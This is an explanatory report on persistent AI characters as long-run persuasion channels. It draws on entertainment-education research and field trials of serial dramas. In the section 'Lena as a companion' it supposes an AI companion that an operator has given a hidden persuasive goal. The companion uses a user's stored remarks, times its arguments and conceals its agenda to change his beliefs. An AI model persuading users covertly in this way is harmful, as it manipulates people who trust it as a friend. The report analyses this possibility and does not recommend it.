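# Persistent AI-generated characters as long-run persuasion channels

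## What persistent AI characters are and why serial drama is the comparison

A persistent AI character is an AI-generated persona that keeps the same name, manner and past, and that the same people meet repeatedly over weeks or months. It may be a private chat partner, a figure in a role-play story, a social media personality or the lead in a video series. Broadcasters have used familiar fictional characters to influence audiences since at least 1950, but many AI characters can also reply to their audience.

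Nobody yet knows how much months of such contact change people's beliefs. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) noted a lack of rigorous long-term studies of AI companionship, and trials of relationships with AI have so far lasted weeks. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from serial drama, an older medium that shows the same audience the same characters for months and has often carried a deliberate message.

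### The main forms

An AI companion talks privately with one user, who turns to it for friendship, romance or support. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to systems whose main purpose is companionship, which excludes general assistants that some users come to treat as friends.

A companion's identity consists largely of stored text. At the start of a session, the software loads a file that gives the character's name, age and history, along with whatever it has saved about the user. A language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, then writes each reply from that material. Even a good-morning message that looks spontaneous is written when a timer prompts the model. The model stays the same between conversations. Fabes and colleagues point out that the persona is therefore completely editable between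 sessions.

The saved notes can go well beyond what the user has said. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of how such systems are set up, describes one called Miru that records the user's emotional triggers, habits and reactions to its past contact. Another, pulse, keeps separate files on its own character, the user and how the two get along, and the software prompts the model to update any file unchanged for 30 days. According to *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), this memory gives the relationship a shared past for teenagers, who read changes to the platform as changes in the relationship.

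A role-play persona is a character with whom a user acts out a story. Lee and Joseph (2026), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, examined 2.1 million opening messages from characters that Character.AI users had built, mostly for other users to talk to. By a conservative count, roughly one in four came from an existing film, game, book or other fandom. One user sets the premise, then a second user and the model write the story together. Only 4 per cent of the sampled characters had the long definition that the platform allows, which leaves much of the personality to the model. A persona counts as persistent only when the same user keeps returning to it.

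An AI influencer posts publicly to followers. *Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026) describes how one is made. An agency, brand or single operator writes a brief with a name, age, city and backstory, then adapts an image model to reference pictures to keep the face the same across hundreds of posts. A language model may draft the captions and the replies to direct messages. *Characteristics of Human-Like Virtual Profiles in Relation to Audience Reach and Engagement* (Lebrecht, Tam and colleagues, 2026) coded 157 human-like female profiles on Instagram and found that 122 kept a stable look, behaviour and story. The sample included only large accounts, so the figure is not evidence that consistency made them popular. Such influencers already promote causes as well as products. *From anthropomorphism to prosocial intention* gives the example of Noonoouri, a virtual persona associated with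 veganism and opposition to fur.

The last form is the recurring character in AI-made video, especially in microdramas, which are soap operas made for phones. *Is China's $7 Billion AI Microdrama Addiction Machine the Future of Hollywood?* (Chan, 2026) describes episodes of about a minute, dozens to a season, with Chinese platforms reportedly releasing hundreds of AI-made titles a day. A whole season may therefore give viewers little more than an hour with its characters, much less than a typical soap opera does. *Character.AI's Latest Bet Is Microdramas That Talk Back* (Yildirim, 2026) reports one company's attempt to extend that contact. In July 2026, Character.AI announced a set of microdramas whose characters viewers could chat with after each episode. A studio team produced the shows, so only the conversations were AI-generated.

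### Entertainment-education, from telenovelas to village radio

Entertainment-education is drama made both to entertain and to change knowledge, attitudes or behaviour. Singhal and Rogers (2004) define it in *The Status of Entertainment-Education* as "purposely designing and implementing a media message to both entertain and educate".

An early example is *The Archers*, a British radio soap opera designed in 1950 to teach the public about farming. The Latin American version grew out of a commercial hit, the Peruvian telenovela *Simplemente María* (1969–70), which ran for 300 episodes and followed a struggling single mother who becomes a fashion designer. Observers credited it with increasing interest in sewing and adult literacy. Singer, whose sales in Peru had grown, gave the lead actress a gold sewing machine.

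Miguel Sabido, a producer at the Mexican network Televisa, set out to get such results. His serial *Ven Conmigo* ("Come with Me") promoted adult literacy classes over 280 half-hour episodes, five a week. The Communication Initiative's *Ven Conmigo*, a short profile of the programme, repeats a claim that enrolment rose by 63 per cent to over 800,000. Sabido (2021), in *Miguel Sabido's Entertainment-Education*, puts the number who enrolled at more than half a million. The two accounts also give different years for the serial's start, and neither includes a comparison group.

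Three telenovelas on family planning followed between 1976 and 1979. Sabido links them to a fall in Mexico's population growth rate from 3.7 to 2.4 per cent in five years. The campaign also included a radio serial, brochures and a daily television segment, and Sabido insists that his method works only when the government also provides the services. It is therefore impossible to tell from the national figures how much of the fall was due to the telenovelas.

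The method then spread to India, where Sabido taught a workshop for television producers at the request of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi. They went on to make the serial *Hum Log*. In Africa, the main medium was radio. *Serial Melodrama* (2006), an article from the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA), reports that the Ethiopian serial *Yeken Kignit* reached nearly half the country's adults, and that three times as many women listeners as non-listeners sought HIV tests. People who choose to follow a drama about health may differ from those who do not, so this kind of comparison can easily overstate the drama's effect.

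The article is more useful on technique. Each storyline has a character who makes bad choices, one who sets a good example, and a "transitional" character who wavers between them and holds most of the audience's sympathy. In Tanzania's *Twende na Wakati*, a philandering truck driver develops AIDS, his wife nurses him until he dies, and their son must decide which parent's example to follow. The serials avoid sensitive subjects for the first several months. William Ryerson, who founded an organisation that makes such serials, explained that by then listeners know the characters and tend to accept changes in them that go against custom.

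### How close the comparison is

That delay is the main reason to start from serial drama. An advertisement lasts seconds, and most persuasion experiments take a single sitting. A human friendship can last years, but a friend has no sponsor or script. Entertainment-education serials are written to convey a message through characters the audience follows for a long time, and researchers have studied them for decades. Their length also gives audiences time to feel that they know a character (a parasocial relationship) and to become absorbed in the story (transportation).

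| | Broadcast serial | Persistent AI character |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | One to five episodes a week, for months or years | Any time the user opens the app or feed, for weeks or months |
| Two-way talk | None during an episode; letters reach the writers later | Immediate with companions and role-play personas; comments and messages with influencers |
| Audience | Shared: neighbours follow the same story | Private for companions and role-play; shared for influencers and video |
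| Personal tailoring | To a country or social group | To one user in private chat; slight in public posts |
| Who writes the plot | A writing team, often under an agreed set of values | User and model together in chat; an agency, brand or studio for influencers and video |
| Cost | High for as long as the serial runs | Low for each extra conversation or post |
| Changing the message later | Possible in new episodes only | Possible between sessions, for every user at once |

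Expense limited who could run a persuasive serial drama, but it limits who can run an AI character much less. The Communication Initiative's *Institutional Review of Educational Radio Dramas* compared fourteen projects and found that none would have existed without outside funding and that some needed sponsors for ten years or more. One writer in Burundi produced over 400 episodes at a stretch. *AI-Generated Microdramas Are Real — and Thriving Under Our Noses* (Patton, 2026) puts the cost of AI-made microdramas at $20,000 for an hour of content. An AI companion needs no scriptwriter, actor or airtime for its next reply.

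Serials were also expensive enough to need partners, who wanted to know the message in advance. Sabido had everyone involved, including the government and sponsors, sign a written list of the values a serial would promote. Some other projects improvised, but anyone could still listen to the result. A companion's operator needs no such agreement. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) describes the company as remaining inside the relationship, where it governs what the companion may express and can alter or end it at scale. An operator could therefore introduce a message in the sixth month, to users who formed their attachment when there was none, whereas Sabido's writers had to plan the message from the first episode. Users do notice some changes, as the teenagers' reactions to platform updates suggest, but a small shift in what a character tends to recommend would be much harder to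 spot than a new personality.

Discussion among listeners may have helped the serials a good deal. Papa and Singhal (2009) looked for the influence of the Indian radio serial *Taru* in the conversations it started among villagers, and Ryerson likewise believes that characters give people the language to discuss what was taboo. Private companions lack this shared audience, because each user has a separate conversation and doesn't learn what the neighbours heard. An influencer with a large following is closer to a broadcast serial. Unlike a radio character, though, a chatbot can respond to a person's particular objection. Companions may therefore have less effect on a community's norms than results from serials suggest, and more effect on one person's doubts.

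Entertainment-education serials also differ from most AI companions in purpose, because they are made to deliver a message, while most companions are made to keep a user company and have no particular message. The serials suggest what might happen if someone gave a companion a message to deliver.

### What counts as a change

Studies of serial dramas and experiments with chatbots measure different outcomes, and success on one measure may not carry over to another. Suppose a character often mentions drinking tap water. A user who learns that the city tests its water every day has gained knowledge. A belief is anything the user takes to be true, correctly or not, such as that tap water is as safe as bottled water. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable feeling, here towards drinking tap water. An intention would be a plan to stop buying bottled water, and the behaviour would be actually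 stopping.

Perceived norms are beliefs about other people. *I have learned that nothing is given for free*, a study of a Tanzanian radio drama, distinguishes what people think others do from what they think others ought to do. A user might come to believe that most of their neighbours drink tap water, and start drinking it too, while still privately suspecting that it is unsafe.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of Entertainment-Education interventions* notes that, in existing models of health behaviour, knowing more about a problem is not enough to change behaviour. People's attitudes, intentions and confidence in their own ability must also change. Behaviour depends on circumstances too, since a drama cannot raise contraceptive use where no clinic stocks contraceptives. Singhal and Rogers's definition lists knowledge, attitudes, norms and behaviour as the targets,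 and does not name belief separately. Many studies of serial dramas follow that list, so they provide only indirect evidence about belief.

### Reading the size of an effect

A hypothetical trial shows how researchers express these changes in numbers. They recruit 2,000 people and randomly give half of them access to an AI character that occasionally speaks up for tap water. The other half get an equally engaging character that never mentions it (a placebo chat). After eight weeks, everyone rates the statement "tap water is as safe as bottled" from 0 to 100. The first group averages 53 and the second 50.

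The 3-point gap is the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not the person received it. It counts everyone in the first group, including those who never opened the app. Dropping them would bias the comparison, because people who keep using a chatbot for eight weeks may have been more open to its views from the start.

Whether three points is a large difference depends on how much people's answers vary. The usual measure of that spread is the standard deviation (SD). Suppose the SD is 20 points. If the answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within 20 points of the average. The SD effect is the difference between the groups divided by the SD, which here is 3 ÷ 20, or 0.15 SD. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about its 56th percentile. SD effects let researchers compare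 results from a 100-point scale with results from a seven-point one, but the same SD effect may matter more for a belief about an election than for a belief about water, or the reverse.

Suppose only 60 per cent of the first group ever talked to their character, and nobody in the second group had access to it. Researchers estimate the complier effect, which is the effect on people who received the treatment because they were assigned to it, by dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in take-up, which gives 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 points, or 0.25 SD. If 10 per cent of the second group had found the tap-water character on their own, the divisor would shrink to 0.5 and the estimate would rise to 6 points. The calculation assumes that assignment had no effect on people whose use of the character it did not change. The estimate applies only to people who used the character because it was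 offered to them, and they may differ from people who seek out a companion on their own.

When the researchers ask again six months later, the gap between the two groups has narrowed from 3 points to 1. Persistence is the share of the initial effect that remains at a later measurement, here one-third. A larger initial effect can leave less behind if it fades faster. For example, an initial effect of 6 points with 10 per cent persistence would shrink to 0.6 points over the same six months.

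## Theories of how familiar characters change minds

Researchers have several explanations of how a fictional character might change what an audience believes. Most predate chatbots and assume that the audience cannot reply to the character. Some describe an effect that lasts about as long as the episode, while others describe one that takes months to build.

A hypothetical radio serial with 40 weekly episodes illustrates where the theories differ. The main character, Lena, is a market trader with a baby son and a fear of the measles vaccine. The vaccine hardly comes up in the first ten episodes. Then a child on her street catches measles, and Lena starts asking questions. In episode 25 she walks to the clinic but turns back at the door. In episode 33 she goes in and has her son vaccinated. He has a fever that night but is fine by morning, and he stays well when measles spreads through the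 market.

### Learning from what happens to Lena

Albert Bandura argued that people learn much of what they know by watching others and seeing what happens to them. *Social Cognitive Theory of Mass Communication* (Bandura, 2001) divides this process into four steps. Listeners must first pay attention to Lena. They must then remember what she did, usually as a general rule, such as that a worried parent can ask the nurse. Next they have to act on the rule, which takes some skill and often some help. Finally they need a motive, which might be Lena's relief or their own sense of what a good parent does. People do not act on everything they learn, so a father may remember Lena's visit in detail and still not vaccinate his own child.

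Much depends on self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do something. Bandura gave an example in a talk printed in The Psychologist as *Social cognitive theory goes global* (2009). A survey for a Mexican literacy serial found that some people stayed away from classes because they thought only the young could learn to read. Others doubted their own ability, or felt that no educated person would want to spend time on them. The writers gave these doubts to characters and had an instructor answer them.

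Sabido built his serials on Bandura's theory. Lena is the transitional character here. The positive role model could be her sister, who has her children vaccinated on time, and the negative one an uncle who sells herbal cures and spreads rumours about the clinic. According to the Communication Initiative's *Sabido Methodology*, the audience must see the models rewarded or punished, so the uncle's daughter would probably end up in hospital.

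The transitional character, who struggles at first and then changes, is supposed to do most of the persuading. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024), a review of research on stories, explains that audiences can identify with her early struggles and that her success makes them feel more capable of changing too. It cites an experiment on COVID-19 vaccines with African American participants. A story whose narrator was sceptical at first and later came to favour the vaccine persuaded people more than a story that favoured it from the beginning.

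A character who changes her mind may not persuade the people who most need persuading. *Story-Driven Insights* (Igartua, González-Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 927 people watched short videos meant to rebut rumours about immigrants. The protagonist supported immigrants throughout, came round to supporting them, or gave no opinion. More prejudiced viewers identified less with either supporter than with the protagonist who gave no opinion, and the convert did no better with them than the consistent supporter, perhaps because they saw her as a defector. But in a study of a television storyline about vaccines, summarised by the Communication Initiative, viewers' attitudes moved towards the story's position whether or not they already believed that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. Neither study gave viewers months to grow fond of a character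 before she changed her mind, which is the part of Sabido's method most likely to matter with sceptics.

Bandura's theory predicts a late, gradual change over months, because listeners have little reason to copy Lena until episode 33, when her decision starts to benefit her. Bandura argues that media can influence people directly or through family, neighbours and local groups, and he credits the social path with most changes in behaviour. A new habit should therefore last where a spouse approves of it and the clinic treats people well, and lapse otherwise. Bandura also reported that Tanzanians who heard more of a serial on family planning discussed the subject more with their spouses and took up contraception more often. This pattern fits the theory, but keen listeners may already have been readier to change.

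### Absorption in her story

A listener absorbed in Lena's story may not think of objections. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, define transportation as a melding of attention, imagery and feelings in which a person loses touch with some facts about the real world. They propose three ways it could change beliefs. It could reduce counter-arguing, which means silently objecting to a message. It could make events in the story feel like first-hand experience, which strongly shapes attitudes. It could also create strong feelings about the characters, whose opinions would then carry more weight. The first proposal rests on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's claim that people believe what they hear by default and that disbelieving takes extra effort.

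Green and Brock tested the idea in four experiments, mostly with a true story about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl in a shopping mall. Readers who reported more transportation held beliefs closer to those the story implied, and found fewer false notes in it. Such readers might have been more sympathetic to the story anyway, so in the last experiment, with 258 people, the researchers deliberately reduced transportation by telling some readers to look for words too hard for a ten-year-old. Those readers' beliefs moved less. It generally made no difference whether the researchers labelled a story as fact or fiction.

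Slater and Rouner (2002), in *Entertainment-Education and Elaboration Likelihood*, reached a similar view starting from the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of ordinary persuasion developed by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. In that model, people who have the motive and ability to think about a message weigh its arguments, while others rely on cues such as the speaker's looks. Slater and Rouner extended the model to drama. They proposed that audiences are busy following the plot and characters, and so have less motive to argue with the drama's message. They predicted that the message would work best when the story is appealing and well made, the characters resemble the audience, and the persuasion is unobtrusive.

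According to the original model, however, attitudes last when people have thought hard about the arguments. If Lena persuades people by keeping them from thinking hard, the effect should wear off quickly. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) describes this possibility and two others. The effects of stories and of factual messages might fade at the same rate, as newer messages displace both. Or the effects of stories might fade more slowly, and even grow (a delayed increase is called a sleeper effect), because people go on thinking about the characters after the story ends. A weekly serial gives listeners six days between episodes to wonder what Lena will do, so it seems more likely than a single film to have lasting effects of this kind.

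### Sharing her view and knowing her as a friend

Transportation concerns the story as a whole, while identification concerns one character. Jonathan Cohen described identification in 2001 as briefly losing awareness of oneself and taking on the character's feelings, goals and point of view. In episode 25, a transported listener might imagine watching Lena from across the street, while one who identifies with her might imagine standing at the clinic door, frightened. Experiments can separate the two. *Explaining the Effects of Narrative in an Entertainment Television Program* describes research in which revealing the plot in advance changed transportation but not identification, while favourable or unfavourable information about a character changed identification but not transportation.

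Identification is temporary by definition, so it cannot explain a lasting change on its own. Repetition may help explain it. A sceptic who has spent 40 evenings seeing things from Lena's point of view has rehearsed the reasoning of someone who changed her mind, and may find that reasoning easier to follow when his own child's appointment comes up.

In a parasocial relationship, listeners keep their own identity. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea in 1956 to describe the intimacy that audiences felt with radio and television performers, a "seeming face-to-face relationship between spectator and performer". In the talk printed by The Psychologist, Bandura quoted a letter from Usha, a young Indian woman, about the heroine of the serial *Taru*. Usha wrote that at night she felt Taru was speaking to her directly and encouraging her to follow her dreams, and that "she is like my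 elder sister".

This mechanism gives the clearest reason of them all to expect more persuasion after months than after an hour. In episode 2, listeners hear Lena's opinion of the vaccine as a stranger's. By episode 33 they know when she exaggerates and whom she trusts, and they may give her opinion as much weight as a friend's. The same reasoning supports leaving sensitive subjects out of a serial's first months, a practice Ryerson described.

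### When people notice the persuasion

Advice from friends can also annoy people. Jack Brehm's theory of reactance, published in 1966, holds that people value their freedom to choose. When someone seems to restrict it, they feel an urge to take it back, often by doing the opposite of what that person wants. A poster ordering parents to vaccinate their children may therefore harden some parents against vaccination.

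Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's persuasion knowledge model (1994) deals with how people recognise persuasion. Over a lifetime, consumers learn what sellers want and which tactics they use. Once they spot a tactic, they see the event differently, so a compliment on their coat becomes part of a sales pitch. Recognition usually makes people more wary, though Friestad and Wright did not claim that they always resist, since a customer may recognise a pitch and still decide that the product is good. In a long relationship, recognition could also change how people see earlier conversations. A listener who learns in episode 30 that a vaccine manufacturer pays for the serial may reinterpret everything Lena has said since the beginning.

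In 2008 Emily Moyer-Gusé combined these ideas in an account of how entertainment overcomes different kinds of resistance to persuasion. The persuasive intent of a story is less obvious than that of a lecture, and a character who feels like a friend seems less bossy than an official, so both should reduce reactance. Transportation and identification should reduce counter-arguing. Identifying with a character to whom something bad happens should weaken people's belief that it could never happen to them.

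Moyer-Gusé and Nabi tested much of this on 367 students, who watched either an episode of a television drama or a factual programme about the difficulties of teenage pregnancy. The drama produced less reactance by making viewers feel closer to the characters and less aware of any attempt to persuade them. Viewers who identified more with the characters counter-argued less. They also felt more at risk of an unplanned pregnancy, but only when asked again two weeks later, which suggests that some effects of a story take time to appear. Contrary to expectation, viewers who were more transported counter-argued more. Green and Appel suggest that absorbed viewers may argue with a character who is making a mistake, such as by shouting at Lena to go back to the clinic for the vaccine, while accepting the message of the story.

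Green and Appel also report a pooled analysis that found less resistance to stories than to other messages even when the persuasive intent was obvious, so recognizing that intent may reduce persuasion less than the persuasion knowledge model suggests. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic problem for all these theories. It pooled 14 direct comparisons between stories and non-narrative messages with equivalent content and found no significant difference in persuasion, though with so few comparisons it could have missed a modest advantage. The paper suggests that the main strength of stories may be that people choose to watch them. A companion would share that strength, since its users seek it out for company.

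### Beliefs that accumulate

George Gerbner, who began tracking violence on American television in the late 1960s, was more interested in what most programmes had in common than in any single one. His cultivation theory holds that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to think the real world resembles it. For example, heavy viewers of a schedule full of crime should overestimate their own chances of becoming a victim. Programmes can have this effect without arguing for anything. If mothers in every serial had their children vaccinated without comment, viewers might come to assume that everyone does.

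Cultivation effects should be small, develop slowly, and continue for as long as people keep watching. They should be strongest on subjects that viewers have little direct experience of. Bandura similarly argues that people see only a small part of the world directly, and that the more they rely on the media for the rest, the more the media influence them. One serial among dozens could add only a little to such an effect, and 40 episodes may be too few to detect it.

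### Lena as a companion

Now suppose that Lena is an AI companion whose operator wants users to vaccinate their children. One user, Daniel, has a baby daughter and talks to Lena most evenings. In the third week, she mentions that her son's vaccination is due and that she keeps putting it off. Daniel replies that his cousin's boy had a seizure after being vaccinated, and the software saves the remark. Writers of a serial have to guess which fear is most common, but this Lena can address the one Daniel mentioned. A few weeks later, she says she asked a nurse about seizures and tells him the answer. If he sounds irritated, she drops the subject for two weeks. If he mentions that he has been reading about measles, she books her son's appointment sooner. Her views can stay slightly ahead of his as they change, whether that takes 12 weeks or 40.

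People should learn more from the example of a character who can interact with them. Bandura wrote in 2001 that a lack of individual guidance limits one-way mass media, and that interactive technology could provide this guidance. He cited evidence that people find tailored messages more relevant and credible and remember them better. Lena could rehearse with Daniel what to ask the nurse, and this sort of practice builds self-efficacy. Her son and his fever are invented, as were the people and events in the serial, but Green and Brock's readers were mostly indifferent to whether a story was true. The social path would be weaker without a shared audience.

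The sense of knowing Lena should grow too. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) note that AI companions can "talk back", unlike the performers Horton and Wohl had in mind. They draw on social penetration theory, which holds that people grow close by telling each other more and more about themselves. A radio listener could only imagine confiding in Lena, but Daniel has told the AI Lena about his cousin, his marriage and his work, and she remembers. How attached users actually become is a question for the trials.

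Transportation and identification, by contrast, should be weaker when the user has to reply. Green and Appel describe experiments in which a second task, such as counting numbers on the screen, made people less absorbed in a story. Unlike counting, composing a reply is related to the conversation, but it still requires Daniel to think about his own beliefs. Identification requires him to forget himself, which is hard while Lena is asking about his day. Role-play is the likely exception, since the user speaks as a character and each reply advances the plot.

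If users think harder, the quality of the arguments matters more. Green and Appel cite research suggesting that stories help weak arguments, because people examine arguments less in a story, while strong arguments may do better as plain facts. By the same logic, a companion should be worse than a serial at persuading people with poor arguments and better at persuading them with good ones. Under the elaboration likelihood model, a view Daniel reached by thinking it over should also last longer.

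Two-way conversation could increase or reduce reactance. Lena can back off when Daniel bristles, which a broadcast cannot do. But he can also ask her why she keeps mentioning vaccines, and a clumsy answer would reveal that she is meant to persuade him. Gerbner's cultivation theory depends on everyone seeing much the same thing, whereas private conversations vary from user to user. Users might still encounter some of the same assumptions, because one language model can supply them to many companions.

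### Whether conversation brings the objections back

A companion may not be more persuasive than a serial. If stories persuade by suppressing counter-arguing, conversation seems to undo that effect, because Daniel can answer each of Lena's messages with his doubts. He may also feel more committed to a doubt he has typed than to one that only crossed his mind during an episode.

One reply is that trust reduces the urge to object. According to the reasoning Oschatz and Marker describe from research on stories, involvement with a character creates connection and trust, which make people more willing to accept a message that conflicts with their views. Daniel has had months of friendly conversation to build that trust. However, researchers developed this reasoning for characters who never had to defend themselves. A friend who turns out to have an agenda may also lose more trust than a stranger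 would, so trust might stop reducing Daniel's urge to object just when he becomes suspicious.

Another reply seems stronger. When a radio listener thinks of the cousin's seizure during episode 33, nobody answers the objection, and the listener still has it when the serial ends. Daniel gets an answer the same evening, so he may well raise more objections than the listener and still have fewer left at the end. Whether that happens depends on how good the answers are, which the theories of storytelling barely cover.

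The theories lead to several predictions that evidence can test:

- A serial should have most of its effect after the transitional character has changed and visibly benefited, and should affect people more the more episodes they follow.
- A story should persuade people more than a plain message with the same content, especially those who are most absorbed in it.
- Changes that come from absorption should fade faster than changes that come from weighing arguments, unless people keep thinking about the characters.
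- The same message should be more persuasive from a character people have known for weeks than from one they have just met.
- Telling people that a character is trying to persuade them should reduce the effect.
- Years of heavy viewing should shift beliefs slowly, and mostly on subjects that viewers have not experienced for themselves.
- A chatbot that answers each user's objections should change more minds than one that gives everybody the same material.

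## Field trials of entertainment-education serials

Researchers in Africa and Mexico have tested educational dramas on audiences ranging from a few hundred people in one town to the listeners of a national broadcaster. Only two of the seven trials in the table kept people listening for a year or more. The other five used a few hours of drama or less, and two of those teams surveyed people months later. These late surveys can show how long the effect of a short drama lasts, but not what a long acquaintance with a character adds.

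| Drama | Exposure | Comparison group | When researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Twende na Wakati*, Tanzania | Two episodes a week for two years | An area whose station aired other programmes | Every year, while the serial was on air |
| *Musekeweya*, Rwanda | Four 20-minute episodes a month for a year | Health drama | At the end of the year |
| *MTV Shuga*, Nigeria | About three hours over two weekends | Series with no educational content | Eight to nine months later |
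| Forced-marriage drama, Tanzania | Two hours in one sitting | HIV drama | Two weeks and 15 months later |
| *Wahapahapa*, Tanzania | Just under two hours in one sitting | Forced-marriage drama | Two weeks later |
| Police-reporting drama, Tanzania | 90 seconds | No drama | During the same interview |
| Soap opera in Quialana, Mexico | 57 minutes in one day | The same drama heard privately, or no drama | Over the next few days |

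### A year or more of listening

*Twende na Wakati*, a radio serial about a philandering truck driver, went on air in 1993. Everett Rogers and colleagues compared the areas served by seven Radio Tanzania stations that carried it with the area around Dodoma, where an eighth station broadcast other programmes until 1995. The Communication Initiative's *Effects of an Entertainment-Education Radio Soap Opera on Family Planning*, a summary of their 1999 paper, describes annual surveys of about 2,750 households and records from 79 health clinics.

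According to The Communication Initiative's *Impact Data*, the share of married women who said they used family planning rose from 25 per cent in 1993 to 33 per cent in 1995 in the area where the serial aired. Around Dodoma, where it did not air, the share fell from 51 to 46 per cent. The difference between the two changes is an apparent effect of 13 percentage points. The same calculation gives 17 points for sexually active men and 11 points for favourable attitudes to family planning.

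These numbers are less reliable than they look because they come from a comparison with only one area, around Dodoma. That area was considerably more urban, and contraceptive use among married women started out twice as high there. Whatever reduced use around Dodoma adds to the serial's apparent effect, and among men that drop accounts for 10 of the 17 points. The gap between the two areas was also so large at the start that it might have narrowed without the serial.

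The clinic records strengthen the case for a real effect because they do not depend on what people tell interviewers. New family planning clients in the broadcast area rose from 30 to 45 a month during the serial's first six months, while numbers around Dodoma stayed roughly level until late 1994. Rogers and colleagues also saw adoption rise around Dodoma after the serial reached the area in 1995.

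The Communication Initiative reports that by 1995, 53 per cent of people in the broadcast area had heard at least one episode, and about a third of the population tuned in every week. The 13-point gap is an average over everyone, so if the serial affected only those who had heard it, the effect on them would have to be about 25 points. That seems a lot for a radio serial, so either something else caused part of the gap, or listeners persuaded people who had not listened.

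Rogers and colleagues thought that much of the serial's effect came from people talking about it. Among married women who listened to the serial and discussed it with their husbands, 64 per cent adopted family planning, against 19 per cent of other women. Some of those couples were probably keener on family planning from the start, so the gap may overstate the effect of discussion.

*Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) reports a field trial of *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), a Rwandan radio serial that began ten years after the 1994 genocide. In the serial, two communities fall out over land and government favours until one attacks the other, while a boy and girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth movement for peace. Censorship kept the words Hutu and Tutsi out of the script, but listeners could tell which group each community represented.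 Paluck matched twelve Rwandan communities in pairs and randomly assigned one of each pair to hear *Musekeweya*. The other heard *Urunana*, a soap opera about reproductive health and AIDS.

Forty adults in each community took part, 480 in all. Once a month, a research assistant played four episodes to each group on a portable stereo over drinks, for a total of about 16 hours of drama in a year. Between 35 and 40 people came to each session. This is the only one of the seven trials in which nearly everyone had many hours of exposure spread over many months.

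At the end of the year, interviewers read out statements and people pointed to one of four circles to show how far they agreed. *Musekeweya* taught that mass violence builds up gradually and that bystanders share the blame for it, but its listeners were no more likely to believe either claim than listeners to the health drama. They were slightly less likely to believe that traumatised people can recover, the opposite of what the writers intended.

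However, listeners' sense of how people do and should behave had changed. Someone who would otherwise have had a 50 per cent chance of telling their children to marry within their own group had about a 40 per cent chance after a year of *Musekeweya*. Listeners were also more inclined to say that people should speak up when they disagree and should talk about painful experiences. They were no more convinced that marriage between groups brings peace, so they seem to have become more accepting of such marriages without being persuaded by that argument.

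Paluck also observed how people behaved. At a goodbye party, her team gave each community a stereo and cassettes to share, and two researchers discreetly wrote down the discussion. In the health-drama communities, someone usually proposed handing everything to the local authority, and the rest agreed. The researchers noted one dissenting opinion across all six of those communities, compared with seven in the *Musekeweya* communities, and the counts were the same for remarks about the group's ability to cooperate. These numbers are small, but the stereo was valuable and the participants believed that the study was over.

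Paluck concluded that the drama had changed participants' perceived norms and behaviour but not their personal beliefs. Their beliefs may have stayed the same partly because they had lived through the events themselves. Sixty-nine per cent had lost at least one relative in 1994, and one participant said of the violence that "it fell upon us like a sudden rain". A radio character who taught that violence builds slowly contradicted their memories. The result fits the views of Gerbner and Bandura, who both expected media to have most influence on matters that people have not experienced themselves.

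The distinction between beliefs and norms is less clear than the conclusion suggests. Paluck counted "It is naive to trust" as a norm, although many people would call it a belief. Another of her norm statements concerned what respondents told their own children. Both groups also agreed so strongly with some of the belief statements that their answers had little room to change. A safer conclusion is that the drama changed what people thought they and others should do, but not their theories of why violence happens.

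Neither long trial varied how many months its serial ran, so neither can show whether a shorter serial would have worked as well. Paluck did not return after the year ended, and once *Twende na Wakati* reached Dodoma, no area remained without it.

### A few hours, with a survey months later

*MTV Shuga* is a television drama about young Africans, sex and HIV. Banearjee, La Ferrara and Orozco-Olvera (2019), in *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change*, tested its third season in 80 urban and semi-urban locations in south-west Nigeria before it was widely available there. They screened it in 54 randomly chosen locations and screened *Gidi Up*, a series with a similar setting and no educational content, in the other 26. Viewers aged 18 to 25 watched eight 22-minute episodes of *Shuga*, four on one weekend and four on the next.

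Invitees did not know in advance what they would see, so people who disliked the subject of HIV could not stay away for that reason. In the *Shuga* locations, 77 per cent of those invited came to at least one screening. Banerjee and colleagues report intention-to-treat effects.

At least eight months later, the team handed out vouchers for a free HIV test and counted how many people used them. The rate was 3.3 per cent in the *Gidi Up* locations. *Shuga* raised it by 3.1 points, nearly doubling it, though more than nine in ten people still did not take the test. The estimated effect on those who attended a screening was about 4 points. Knowledge about HIV improved by 0.13 SD and attitudes towards people who have it by 0.10 SD.

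Viewers tended to learn what they had seen happen to a character. In one scene a nurse tells the heroine that she needs a second test after three months, and viewers were four to five percentage points more likely to know this. A subplot follows a boy with HIV who struggles to keep his place in a football team. Support for letting such a boy play was 66 per cent in the comparison group and about five points higher among viewers.

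*Shuga* repeatedly stressed condoms, but condom use did not change, whether researchers measured it by asking people or by offering them a choice between condoms and cash. Viewers did report fewer overlapping relationships. Among women, the chlamydia infection rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the comparison group's 3.1 per cent, a difference of more than half, but with so few cases the result is only weakly significant and could be due to chance.

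An effect on behaviour eight months after three hours of television is impressive. Banerjee and colleagues did not survey viewers straight after the screenings, so it is hard to tell how the effect changed over those months. It might have been larger at first and faded, or grown as people had more occasions to think about testing.

The trial also bears on two of the theories about stories. Viewers who said they had been absorbed in *Shuga*, or had identified with its characters, showed larger gains in knowledge, as Green and Brock would predict. However, they answered those questions at the follow-up, and they may have been more receptive to begin with. Banerjee and colleagues left out a comparison with a plain lecture on the same facts because earlier information campaigns had done little to reduce risky sex.

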